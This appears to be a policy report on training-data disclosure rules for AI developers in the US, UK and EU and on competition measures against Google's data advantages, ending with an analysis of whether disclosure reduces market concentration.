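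State officials largely kept regulating AI after Trump's executive order. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that the order worried officials in California, which has passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed his order. By June 2026, states were increasingly passing AI laws despite his warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Some Republicans also want room for state laws. Maloy, who represents Utah, praised the SAFE AI Act for letting states set their own safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues propose a middle position, with states trying out new policies but coordinating them to limit the burden on developers.

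The threat in Congress to AB 2013, California's training-data rule, has faded quickly. Obernolte and Trahan's first proposal, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. The override covered laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not laws on how people use one. Although the draft was about frontier safety, Trahan's office named AB 2013 among the laws it would override, according to the syndicated-news site ArcaMax. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but that its preemption was so broad that the bill was "net-negative as written" (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*).

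The July version of the FRONTIER Act was narrower. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the bill would stop states from imposing their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as the targets. AB 2013 covers ordinary information about data, so it would probably have survived. By December, none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues.

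The White House has also changed its position on frontier models, though apparently not on data. Bullock dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, whose ability to carry out cyberattacks alarmed officials who had previously dismissed such risks. A White House task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration already does. An administration that supervises models this closely can hardly call all state oversight too burdensome, but it could still oppose laws like AB 2013, which do nothing for national security.

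If a court struck down AB 2013 or Congress preempted it, developers that sell in Europe would still have to publish the EU's summary, which Californians could also read. Users of systems available in California but not in the EU would lose the most.

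## The UK's decision to wait on disclosure

No UK law requires AI developers to publish anything about their training data. Parliament came close to passing such a law in 2025 but settled for a report on the subject. The government published that report in March 2026, promising to develop best practice with industry but putting off any decision on legislation. Meanwhile, people in the UK can read the summaries that developers publish for the EU and California, and the government counts this access as a benefit of other countries' rules.

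### The House of Lords amendments

In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on copyright and AI. The government favoured an approach like the EU's, with a copyright exception that would let developers copy works for training unless the owner had opted out, and a requirement that developers be more open about what they used. A bill on other uses of data, such as digital identity checks, was already going through Parliament. Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords as an independent, tried to use that bill to require disclosure without the copyright exception.

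Her amendments went through several versions. They would mainly have required ministers to make regulations forcing AI companies to tell copyright owners which works they had used and how they had obtained them. The EU requires much less disclosure, since its summary does not identify individual works. The Lords passed one version of the amendments by 272 votes to 125 on 12 May 2025.

Kidron argued that British copyright law already required permission for copying, but owners could not enforce it against copying they could not see. Ministers said they supported transparency but did not want to legislate for it separately from licensing, technical standards and the proposed exception. They also objected on procedural grounds, since a disclosure duty would probably need a regulator and the House of Commons can reject a Lords amendment because it would cost public money. The Commons used this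 power, the Lords sent back reworded amendments, and the dispute continued until peers gave way in June.

The compromise is in sections 135 to 137 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Section 135 required ministers to assess the economic impact of each option in the consultation. Section 136 required them to report on the use of copyright works in AI development, including transparency, licensing and enforcement, and section 137 required them to publish a progress statement in the meantime. None of these sections places a duty on developers. The government published the assessment and the report on 18 March 2026, just within the nine months the Act allowed.

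### Four options and 11,520 responses

The consultation's options differed in what developers could copy and what they would have to disclose. The levels of support below come from the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Option | Copying for AI training in the UK | Disclosure of training data | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Do nothing | Needs permission unless a narrow existing exception applies | No new duty | 10% |
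| 1. Strengthen copyright | Needs a licence in all cases | New duty, possibly more detailed than the EU's | 81% |
| 2. Broad exception | Allowed for any work the developer can lawfully access | Little or none | Lowest of the four |
| 3. Exception with opt-out | Allowed unless the owner has opted out | New duty, broadly in line with the EU's | 3% |

Most of the 11,520 responses reflected the views of copyright holders and the creative industries, and many people sent or adapted a template letter, so the 81% does not measure public opinion. But some AI developers also opposed option 3, the government's preference. Creative organisations expected opting out to be so difficult that few owners would manage it, while several developers expected it to be easy, which would leave them too little to train on. The government could not tell which prediction was right, and it dropped option 3 as its preferred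 approach without choosing another.

Disclosure had much wider support, with more than 90% of respondents agreeing that developers should disclose the sources of their training material. The consultation had tied disclosure to options 1 and 3, and the government was now pursuing neither, but it could still have adopted disclosure alone. Creative organisations had asked for disclosure whether or not the rules on copying changed, and many supporters of option 1 were content with existing copyright law and mainly wanted to be able to enforce it.

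AI companies also brought up competition, but to argue for freer access to data. Anthropic told the government that option 2 would foster "robust competition". The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, said the other options would entrench the gap between start-ups and "tech giants". A large company can train its models in a country with more permissive copyright law, while a small British firm may not be able to afford the legal advice. Copyright law could plausibly protect established developers in this way, and disclosure would not prevent this.

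### The form, detail and cost of disclosure

Respondents who agreed on disclosure often disagreed about what developers should disclose. According to the UK government, the News Media Association, which represents news publishers, wanted developers to provide file names, digital identifiers and the names of the publishers whose sites they had scraped. Technology companies preferred to give general descriptions under commitments the industry would design itself.

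Large and small developers said that identifying every work would be difficult and expensive. A single web page can contain an article, a photograph and a chart with three different owners, and no complete register exists to match them against. Developers also discard some of what they collect. The Startup Coalition warned that automated lists would be inaccurate, that start-ups could not afford to pay people to correct them, and that new entrants would leave the market. Creative organisations replied that developers must already know what they trained on, so they would only have to keep a record.

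Both sides are partly right, because they are describing different tasks. A developer that runs a crawler can log the address of each web page it copies at little cost, but it can't so easily find out who owns a photograph on one of those pages. A rule that required only addresses, and left owners to recognise their own, would avoid much of the expense. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets that developers share, told the government that documentation is not an undue burden with the right tools. It also said that well-documented datasets are the most downloaded, though that may be partly because people take more trouble to document datasets that are already popular.

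Some respondents proposed two levels of disclosure. A developer would publish a list of its datasets, then answer individual questions from copyright holders, much as companies must already tell people what personal data they hold about them. The developer would have to reply, which the EU's rule does not require.

The cost of the second level would depend on how many owners sent requests. If 100,000 owners each sent one request that took ten minutes to answer, the developer would need about ten full-time staff for a year. OpenAI could easily afford that, and a little-known start-up would probably get far fewer requests. Competitors would see only the published list.

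The government chose none of these designs. In late 2025 it held a technical working group on transparency. Members agreed that disclosure should be useful in practice, but did not agree on how detailed it should be. The government now plans to develop best practice with industry and other experts, which may inform later legislation. It recognises that a developer may fear losing out if it discloses and its competitors do not. Unlike voluntary best practice, a rule that binds every developer would remove most of that fear.

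### The impact assessment

The government has not estimated what disclosure would cost or what it would be worth. The impact assessment accompanying the UK government's report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), puts no monetary value on the costs and benefits of any option and does not recommend one. Most of its figures describe the size of the sectors at stake, measured in gross value added, the value a sector contributes to the economy.

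| What the figure covers | Gross value added |
|---|---|
| Creative industries, 2024 | £146 billion |
| AI sector, 2024 | £12 billion |
| AI sector, 2030 | £20–90 billion |
| Gain from AI adoption across the economy, 2030 | £55–140 billion |

The first two rows overlap because the creative industries' total includes £62 billion from IT, software and computer services, a category that includes AI developers. The range for 2030 assumes that £12 billion grows by between 10% and 40% a year, and does not take copyright into account.

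If a disclosure rule led developers to delay some models in the UK, and the delay reduced the gain from AI adoption by 1%, the loss in 2030 would be between £550 million and £1.4 billion. If no developer delayed a model, there would be no such loss. The government's figures don't show which outcome is more likely.

The government does cite some evidence about delays. In a survey for CCIA, the trade association that had proposed its own template to the EU, 83% of 500 people in the British AI industry expected a transparency requirement to delay services or features. But the government also observes that leading developers have not withdrawn their models from the EU in response to its transparency requirements. Companies' actual behaviour is better evidence than predictions in an industry survey. However, the EU requires a fairly general summary, and several leading developers had not published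 even that by March 2026, so their behaviour there is a poor guide to how they would respond to a demand for a list of works.

The UK government is unusually direct about concentration, naming "market concentration and high barriers to entry" as a market failure, meaning a reason the market may not produce a good result by itself. It says large firms have an advantage in building models, especially if they own a social media platform or have a deal to train on a platform's posts. Copyright holders also have less bargaining power where a few large developers dominate. In 2024, only four AI developers, all American, made the about 14 major licensing deals with content companies whose parent companies were British.

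The government identifies the problem but does not estimate whether disclosure would reduce it. In the assessment, it discusses small developers mainly as companies that would have to bear the cost. About 94% of British AI companies have fewer than 250 employees, and the government expects a disclosure duty to place a disproportionate burden on any of them it covers. A multinational that already complies with the EU's rule would have little extra to do.

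That supports designing the rule carefully, but it is a weak reason not to have one. The UK has many small firms that fine-tune other companies' models or build products on them. A duty limited to developers that train general-purpose models would exempt most of these firms, and the UK could let small developers list fewer domains, as the EU does. The government does not calculate what such concessions would save, or what a small developer might learn from its larger rivals' disclosures.

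The assessment values the world market for AI training datasets at £2.2 billion, about 1% of global investment in AI in 2024. This figure covers only data that was sold, so it is weak evidence that data is a minor obstacle for newcomers. It leaves out web pages that developers copied for free and conversations they collected from their own users, and the government singles out privileged access to user-generated content as an advantage.

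The government wants better evidence on the licensing market and on how copyright affects the development and use of AI, and it has commissioned research on both. It complains that the details of licensing deals are rarely public, so it is partly waiting for information that companies are keeping secret. The EU's template would not reveal those details either, so ministers would need the power to see the contracts.

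### Parliament's committees and events since March

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee also reported in March 2026, after its own inquiry. It wanted the government to rule out the opt-out exception, base its policy on licensing and make transparency a legal duty. The committee and the government disagree mostly about whether disclosure should come before a mature licensing market. If copyright owners cannot sell licences until they know who is using their work, disclosure has to come first, and waiting for the market to mature delays its growth. The government thinks the market is already growing and may show what kind of disclosure, if any, is necessary. The deals so far support both views, since licensing has grown without a British disclosure law but has mostly benefited large copyright holders, who can find out more about who uses their work and can afford to sue.

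Responsibility for the policy moved in July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). Phelan's public petition, *Protect creators' rights*, then gathered enough signatures to require a government response. It asked for a statutory duty to disclose copyrighted works in enough detail for creators to identify their own. On 27 August the government answered that it was considering what information would be useful, what developers could reasonably provide, and whether government had a role. It had asked much the same questions in its consultation twenty months earlier.

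The promised work on transparency is part of a wider review of how creators can control the use of their work online. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the committee on culture and media, asked in a letter of 13 October when the government would publish this review and which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). The government does not appear to have announced a publication date.

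The UK is also waiting for the courts. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI over its image model Stable Diffusion, which was trained outside the UK. In 2025 the High Court accepted that a model trained abroad could in principle be an infringing copy, but only if it contained or reproduced copies of the works. It found no evidence that Stable Diffusion did. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026. If the High Court's interpretation stands, disclosure will be less useful in British courts than its supporters hope, because a list of training data can prove that a developer copied a photograph abroad but not that the finished model still contains it.

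### The most capable models

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold or California's 10^26, so developers do not have to notify the British government or publish a safety framework, however much compute they use. The government has relied on existing regulators to apply the laws they already enforce to AI. The CMA, for example, has issued principles for foundation models. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, obtained improvements from ten of the world's largest foundation-model developers, according to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026).

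A regulator can therefore influence foreign developers without an AI law, but only on subjects its own law covers. The Information Commissioner can ask a company about the personal data it trained on, but has no general power to ask which novels it used. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) warns that no single body coordinates the many regulators involved, which leaves some people harmed by AI with no means of redress.

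For dangers such as cyberattacks, the government depends on the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests leading models, sometimes before their release. The institute can choose models by their capabilities, so it can study an efficient model that falls below the EU's threshold. But developers cooperate voluntarily. They can refuse access or limit it, and they do not have to reveal that a model exists.

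Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but no bill has followed. In September 2026 Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told a parliamentary committee that the government was keeping the "full range of potential interventions under consideration". A month later the government proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In a critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) writes that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This power would make the voluntary arrangement partly compulsory without a separate AI law.

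The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, such as having no statutory access to models, no mandatory incident reports and no power to stop a dangerous system. None of the ten is about disclosing training data, which British politicians, like American ones, mostly treat as a copyright matter.

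The government remains opposed to a general AI law. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 December that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had told the BBC that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models. Ministers have the same fear about strict copyright rules. The fear is reasonable for rules that no other large market imposes, such as a requirement to license every work in a model trained abroad, but much less convincing for rules that developers already follow elsewhere. If the UK copied California's SB 53, the leading American companies could publish the documents they already produce for California.

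### Critical third parties in finance

British regulators have statutory powers to supervise some technology companies on which many others depend. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then oversee the supplier jointly. The designation test comes closer to measuring dependence directly than the EU's systemic-risk tier does, because it uses neither compute nor market share.

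The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). They cover Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and the local businesses of Microsoft and Oracle (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). In November the Treasury added five more companies, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

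The regime has therefore reached companies that supply AI, but the first four were designated as providers of cloud and other technology services, and BlackRock and Bloomberg are best known for asset management and financial data. There is no clear sign that the Treasury has designated any company because of its AI models, but it may soon have reason to. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found outside suppliers' AI in 53% of the systems that matter most to financial firms.

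Overseeing the cloud companies covers part of this risk, because many banks use AI models through them. If Amazon's data centres failed, the models running there would fail too, and regulators can now ask Amazon how it would cope. Regulators are less able to deal with a model that keeps running but makes the same mistake at every bank that uses it, such as failing to recognise a new kind of fraud. The cloud company could do little about that, since only the developer can retrain the model. Regulators could supervise the developer in the same way only if the Treasury designated it separately.

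## Orders on data use aimed at Google

Disclosure rules cover developers regardless of their market power, whereas competition authorities can place duties on a single company because of its market power. The UK, the US and the EU have all done this to Google, and the EU is also investigating the company under a second law. Some of these measures go well beyond disclosure, allowing publishers to keep their work out of Google's AI and rivals to get data that Google collects from its users.

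The measures are based mainly on Google's power in search, not in AI. Google has about 90% of the EU search market, according to PPC Land, but its Gemini chatbot had less than a quarter of ChatGPT's market share in December 2025. AI companies such as OpenAI may therefore benefit from the measures without having any duties under them.

### What publishers can refuse in the UK

Under a 2024 law, the CMA can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then impose conduct requirements, which are rules that apply only to that company. It designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025 and imposed its first conduct requirement on 3 June 2026. *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains the CMA's reasons. The requirement protects anyone who puts content on the web, from bloggers to the BBC.

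Google uses the same crawler to collect pages for ordinary search results and for AI features such as AI Overviews, the summaries on the results page. Publishers that wanted readers from Google search therefore had to let its AI search features use their pages too, whereas they could block OpenAI's crawler without losing their place in Google's results. An existing control, Google-Extended, let publishers withhold their pages from some of Google's AI products, but not from the AI answers in search.

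Publishers can now refuse the use of their pages for training, including fine-tuning, and for grounding, in which a finished model looks up pages to write or check an answer. They can refuse both uses for AI features inside search and for products outside it, such as the Gemini assistant. By contrast, the EU's public summary does not cover grounding.

The CMA's January proposal did not cover training the models behind search features. Publishers objected that Google could fine-tune those models on articles it was no longer allowed to look up, and the CMA added training to the final version. Google may not rank publishers lower in search, in the UK or abroad, for refusing to let it use their articles.

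The right to refuse does not require Google to remove what a model has already learned. If a newspaper opts out in January 2027, Google must keep its articles out of later training, but a model trained on them in 2026 can stay in use. Google may also take the same articles from open datasets, though it may not pay someone else to crawl the site. The CMA reasons that open datasets are available to everyone. That addresses the concern about Google's advantage over its rivals, but it does little for a newspaper that wants its work left out.

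Publishers also have to accept or refuse some uses together. Google does not have to offer separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. Outside search, one control covers both training and grounding, so a newspaper cannot let Gemini cite its articles without also letting Google train on them. The CMA thought more controls would make the choice too complicated.

Many publishers wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI so that they could block either one independently. The CMA found this about as effective as better controls but more expensive, partly because a small cost for each website adds up across Google's whole index.

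The CMA expects the requirement to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations with Google, although it does not make Google pay for content. Some publishers replied that AI Overviews are now so prominent that they would not dare to withdraw from them. The CMA has promised further measures on fair payment if necessary.

### What Google must tell publishers

Google must publish a clear explanation of how it uses publishers' pages for training and grounding, and what each control covers. It does not have to list the sites it trained on. Publishers asked to see how often Google crawls their pages and for what purpose, but the CMA decided they did not need this information to make an informed choice.

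Google can leave out commercial information if publishing it might significantly harm its legitimate business interests. It must tell the CMA about each omission, and it can't justify one just by saying that the information is currently secret or that disclosure might lead more publishers to opt out. This is a sensible way to handle trade secrets, because the CMA learns about every omission.

Each publisher also gets figures on how often its pages appeared in AI features, how many people clicked on them, and the click-through rate. The figures combine AI Overviews and AI Mode, although many publishers wanted them separately. Google must also label visits that come from AI features, so that publishers can see whether those readers stay or subscribe.

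The CMA's guide, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), gave Google until 3 December 2026 to comply, plus three months to build a control for individual pages. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google began introducing parts of the controls early and planned to offer them worldwide. In November, some publishers were waiting for the click figures before they tried opting out, according to *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). It is too early to know how many publishers will opt out.

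The UK has done less for Google's rivals. On 17 June 2026 the CMA imposed two more requirements, on fair ranking and data portability, according to the law firm Steptoe. Data portability lets users take their own data to another service, so a rival benefits only when individual users decide to do so. KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, had argued in March that the CMA's proposals would do little to make critical data available to competing search engines.

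The CMA has also proposed a screen on which people would choose their search provider. It would have 12 places and be open to AI assistants (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*). A rival that won users this way would collect its own data. But according to PPC Land, a University of Antwerp study found that remedies under EU law had moved about six million people to the Firefox browser and left Google's share of search at about 90%.

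### Search data in the US case

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that accompany it. Google had paid Apple, Android phone makers and others to make it the default search engine, including $20 billion to Apple in 2022.

Mehta's findings bear on the dispute about whether data keeps rivals out. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) summarizes them, citing his rulings. He found that the default agreements covered half of all searches and denied rivals the queries they needed to improve. Mehta called this volume of queries "the essential raw material" of a search engine. Google used the data to improve its results, gained more users and advertising revenue, and spent some of that revenue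 on the next round of agreements.

He also found that extra searches from Windows desktops, where Microsoft's Bing is the default in the Edge browser, helped make Bing's results nearly as good as Google's. This is better evidence for the feedback argument than anything in the agencies' papers on AI, but it concerns search engines, which learn directly from the links people choose. A language model gets most of its knowledge from text, so conversations may improve it less than clicks improve Bing.

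Mehta ordered remedies in September 2025 and entered the final judgment that December. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share three things with "Qualified Competitors":

- **Index data.** Google must provide a single snapshot of certain data from its search index, the database of web pages that it searches. This is meant to give rivals a start on building their own.
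- **User-side data.** Google must share data on how people interact with its search engine, which it uses to improve its own results.
- **Results and ads.** For five years Google must supply search results and text ads that a rival can show on its own site. This is called syndication.

Google does not have to share advertising data, according to Fortune (2025). It also does not have to share data that is largely a product of its own engineering, and rivals have to pay. In the first year, a rival may use Google's results for at most 40% of its queries, and the limit falls after that. The declining limit encourages rivals to build their own search engines instead of reselling Google's.

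AI companies can qualify if, like other applicants, they meet privacy and security standards and have "a plan to invest and compete in or with" one of the two markets. Mehta included them because he saw them as a potential threat to Google's dominance of search. A company that makes a chatbot with web search could plausibly meet the test, but one that only makes an image generator probably could not.

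### The appeal

Google appealed on 16 January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data-sharing and syndication duties during the appeal (MLex's *Google seeks partial stay of judgment in US DOJ's search monopoly lawsuit* (2026)). He refused in May but left Google free to ask again. Data sharing was still months away, so Google could not yet show irreparable harm (MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026)).

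Google's main argument against the remedies, on causation, is that Mehta should have worked out how much ground rivals would have gained without the unlawful agreements, then restored only that. The US Department of Justice replies that nobody can reconstruct more than a decade of competition that never happened, and that Google's own expert accepted that no one would try. It adds that a company that broke the law should bear the risk of this uncertainty. If Google's test became the rule, courts could rarely order a company to share data, because the value of the lost data would nearly always be unknown.

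The government has appealed too. It wants Mehta to reconsider banning Google from paying for default positions. He rejected the ban because he feared it might harm the companies Google pays, and he allowed the payments to continue as long as partners can change the default every year. He also thought the payments were more acceptable now that AI companies had the money to compete with Google, but said he might reconsider if competition did not recover. The outcome could matter as much as the data sharing, because whoever has the default position receives the searches and the data that come with them.

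Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December. The court had not set a date by 21 October. Later that month, Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reported that Google had complained to the district court that the government's proposed measures went further than the remedies order. Because the two sides were still arguing, rivals had probably received little or nothing.

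### The EU investigation into publishers' and YouTube content

Of these measures, the EU's antitrust investigation deals most directly with training data. The European Commission opened it on 9 December 2025 to decide whether Google has abused a dominant position. PPC Land reports that part of the investigation examines whether Google used publishers' pages for AI without appropriate payment or a workable way to refuse. The CMA has addressed much the same problem in Britain.

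The other part concerns YouTube. SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* reports that anyone who uploads a video must let Google use it for various purposes, including training generative models. Google does not pay creators for this use, and YouTube's policies bar other developers from training on the same videos.

If the Commission finds an abuse, it could require Google to let creators refuse to have their videos used for training. Google would then have less video to train on, but its rivals would have no more than before. Alternatively, the Commission could require Google to let other developers train on videos whose creators agree. Rivals would then get training data they cannot get now, and creators would have more than one possible buyer. This second remedy is harder to supervise than the first, but it does more to help newcomers build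 video models.

Fortune (2025) reported that the case risked antagonising the Trump administration, though EU officials denied singling out American companies. The Commission does not appear to have announced a decision or a remedy.

### Search data for AI chatbots in the EU

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets duties in advance for large platforms that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", so the Commission does not have to prove an abuse first, as it would in an antitrust case. Article 6(11) requires Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The data covers what people searched for, which results they saw, how Google ranked those results and what people clicked on.

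Google has had to share search data with rivals since March 2024, but its first offer was of little use. PPC Land reports that the offer left out between 90% and 100% of unique search queries and excluded AI chatbots. Any queries that remained would mostly have been common ones, which even a small search engine sees often enough to learn from.

The European Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify what Google must do, and adopted its decision on 16 July, according to its *Alphabet specification proceedings*. SCL's *European Commission provides binding guidance to Google under DSA* explains that Google must share, in anonymised form, the same data it uses to optimise its own search. AI chatbots that offer search functions can now receive this data. The price depends on what the sharing costs Google, not on what Google thinks the data is worth, according to PPC Land. A price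 based on value could have been too high for the small rivals the duty is meant to help.

The decision spells out a duty that Google had already been under for more than two years. It does not find that Google broke the law, and the European Commission cannot impose fines in proceedings of this kind.

### Google's objections and the authorities' replies

Privacy is Google's most serious objection to sharing search data. People search for things they would tell nobody, and removing the account name may not hide who they are. A search that contains a woman's name, her village and an illness identifies her. Such searches are rare, so a filter that deletes rare queries protects her. But rivals most need these rare queries, because they have seen too few of them to learn which results are good.

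The US and EU authorities have responded differently to Google's concern. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* reports that in the US, a technical committee will help set privacy and security standards before anyone receives data. Mehta has not rejected Google's concern, finding only that the court did not yet have "any concrete point of reference for the harms". The European Commission worked out several layers of anonymisation with privacy experts and relies on contracts and audits to stop recipients misusing the remaining data. This gives rivals much better data than Google's method did, but an audit can only discover a leak after it has happened.

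Google argues that advertisers would suffer if it had to supply ads to any Qualified Competitor, because it would be less able to detect fraud on those companies' sites (MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*). The admission standards partly answer this, but they concern data security, and a company could store search records safely while still showing ads on a site with many fake clicks.

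In the UK, Google objected that publishing accuracy figures for its AI answers would help people manipulate its systems and reveal sensitive information to competitors. The CMA agreed not to require the figures, partly because figures from Google alone would not let anyone compare it with other services. Google must still explain how it measures accuracy.

Google raised its objections about product quality mostly in the UK. It said page-level controls would require constant recrawling and would confuse users. The CMA saw no evidence that more crawling was necessary and noted that Google already offers similar controls for other purposes. Google also said withholding pages from fine-tuning could make its ranking worse. The CMA expected any loss of quality to be small, because Google has a very large index and can pay for content it needs. Google later said it did not expect to have to build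 another control for fine-tuning. The CMA removed some of Google's evidence from the published decision as confidential, so outsiders cannot fully check these judgements.

Google also complained that the British rules could "place Google under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". The CMA answered that its requirement addresses problems caused by Google's position in search. Publishers can already block most other AI companies' crawlers without losing their place in Google's results, so extending the rule to those companies would do little to help publishers.

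### Compared with a public summary

| Measure | Who can use it | What they get | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Anyone | A general description of a model's training data | In force |
| UK publisher requirement | Anyone whose web content Google shows to UK users in AI answers | A right to refuse training and grounding; figures on their own pages | Compliance due since 3 December; control for individual pages due by March 2027 |
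| US search judgment | Approved rivals, including some AI companies | Index and user data; search results and ads | On appeal |
| EU decision under the DMA | Competing search engines and chatbots with search | Anonymised data on searches, rankings, views and clicks | Adopted in July 2026 |
| EU antitrust investigation | Possibly publishers, YouTube creators and rival developers | Nothing yet | Open |

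For a publisher, the British requirement is more useful than a summary. A newspaper might learn from a summary that Google trained on its site, but it would then have to complain, negotiate or sue. Under the conduct requirement, it can refuse to let Google use its content. A summary would still help, because a newspaper that has opted out can't see whether Google obeys and has to rely on the CMA, which receives compliance reports. If Google published a proper list of scraped domains, the newspaper could check whether its site appeared in the summary of a model trained entirely after it opted out. If the summary also named the open datasets, the newspaper could see whether Google had got its articles another way.

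The American and European orders give rivals the data itself, which a description can't replace. A chatbot company could use records of searches and clicks to find better pages for its model to draw on. It would still need text, images and video to train the model, and neither order supplies them.

Both orders also leave out people's conversations with chatbots, which competition agencies fear could widen an early lead in AI. OpenAI, not Google, would be the obvious first target for an order covering that data, but an authority would first have to show that OpenAI had market power of its own or had broken competition law.

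## Does disclosure reduce concentration?

Nobody appears to have compared concentration among AI developers before and after a training-data disclosure rule, and any effect would be hard to detect so soon after the first rules began to apply. The claim that disclosure weakens concentration therefore depends on how people would use the information. Copyright holders might get better terms for their work, newcomers might learn which data to use, customers might switch suppliers, and regulators and researchers might discover abuses.

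### Better terms for copyright holders

A copyright holder can use a training-data summary to bargain with a developer only if she can find her work in it, has a legal claim that the developer would pay to settle, and owns enough work that her refusal to license it would matter. A large website would probably appear in a proper list of scraped domains, but most individual authors would not. The leading laboratories do not appear to have published such lists, and courts are still deciding what claims owners have.

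Most authors would gain little leverage by refusing to let developers train on their work. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) notes that the marginal value of one work in a huge collection is often close to zero. A developer that trained on a million novels would lose little by leaving one out, so its author could not charge much for permission even if she had proof of copying. A publisher with 100,000 novels could charge a substantial fee, so disclosure helps most where somebody already controls a large collection.

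*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) examined 24 major deals and found that only seven paid the original creators. The others paid intermediaries such as Reddit, which receives $60 million a year from Google for what its users wrote. Journalists at *Le Monde* get 25% of the newspaper's AI revenue, but they had a union to negotiate for them.

Even a company with a lot of content may be in a weak position. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (2025) models a content company that decides how much data to share with a competing AI platform, which then decides how much to buy from outside experts. In some cases in the model, the company is willing to pay the platform to take its data. Reported payments go from platforms to content companies, so this may be rare in practice.

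Better terms for copyright holders would not necessarily make AI less concentrated. If a newspaper used a training-data summary to win $20 million from OpenAI, the payment would not create a new developer. Newcomers would benefit only if the newspaper also licensed its archive to them at a price they could afford. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that most large licences are non-exclusive, which leaves those sellers free to license to newcomers too. However, they know only about deals that became public, and the 78 they mapped made up a relatively concentrated market.

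### What newcomers could learn

A newcomer benefits from a rival's training-data summary if the summary reveals sources the newcomer had not thought of and shows which of them matter, and if the newcomer can get them too. Open Future expects developers' lists of scraped sites to be nearly identical, while xAI has told a court that competitors would rush to acquire any sources they lacked. Both could be right if developers copy much the same web pages but differ in their specialist collections. The EU template requires the least detail about those collections.

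Outsiders also can't easily tell from a list why a developer chose a source. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that developers build datasets by improvising and revising, then describe the process as if it had been orderly. Outsiders do not know how the leading laboratories' crawlers find new pages or prioritise them. If a gardening forum appears in a summary, the developer may have found it unusually useful, or its crawler may simply have followed a link.

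A summary could still help newcomers decide which datasets to buy. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe a "verification paradox" in data markets, where buyers cannot judge a dataset without examining it, but anyone who examines it can copy it. If a newcomer knew that a leading laboratory had paid for a dataset, it would have some evidence of quality without seeing the data. This would work only if the laboratory named its private datasets.

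Suppose a start-up with $20 million wants to build a general-purpose language model. It reads a leading laboratory's training-data summary, with every part of the EU template completed.

| Subject | What the start-up learns | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, with links | The laboratory's quality filters |
| Scraped websites | 200,000 of the 2 million domains, and when the laboratory collected them | The other domains, and any pages that have since closed to crawlers |
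| Licensed data | That the laboratory licensed some text | The sellers, the terms and a licence of its own |
| User data | That the laboratory trained on data from its chatbot | The data |
| Synthetic data | The name of a released model that wrote some examples | The examples, and perhaps permission to use that model for training |
| The mix | That the total exceeds 10 trillion tokens | The share from each source |
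| Compute | Nothing | The amount used, and the money to match it |

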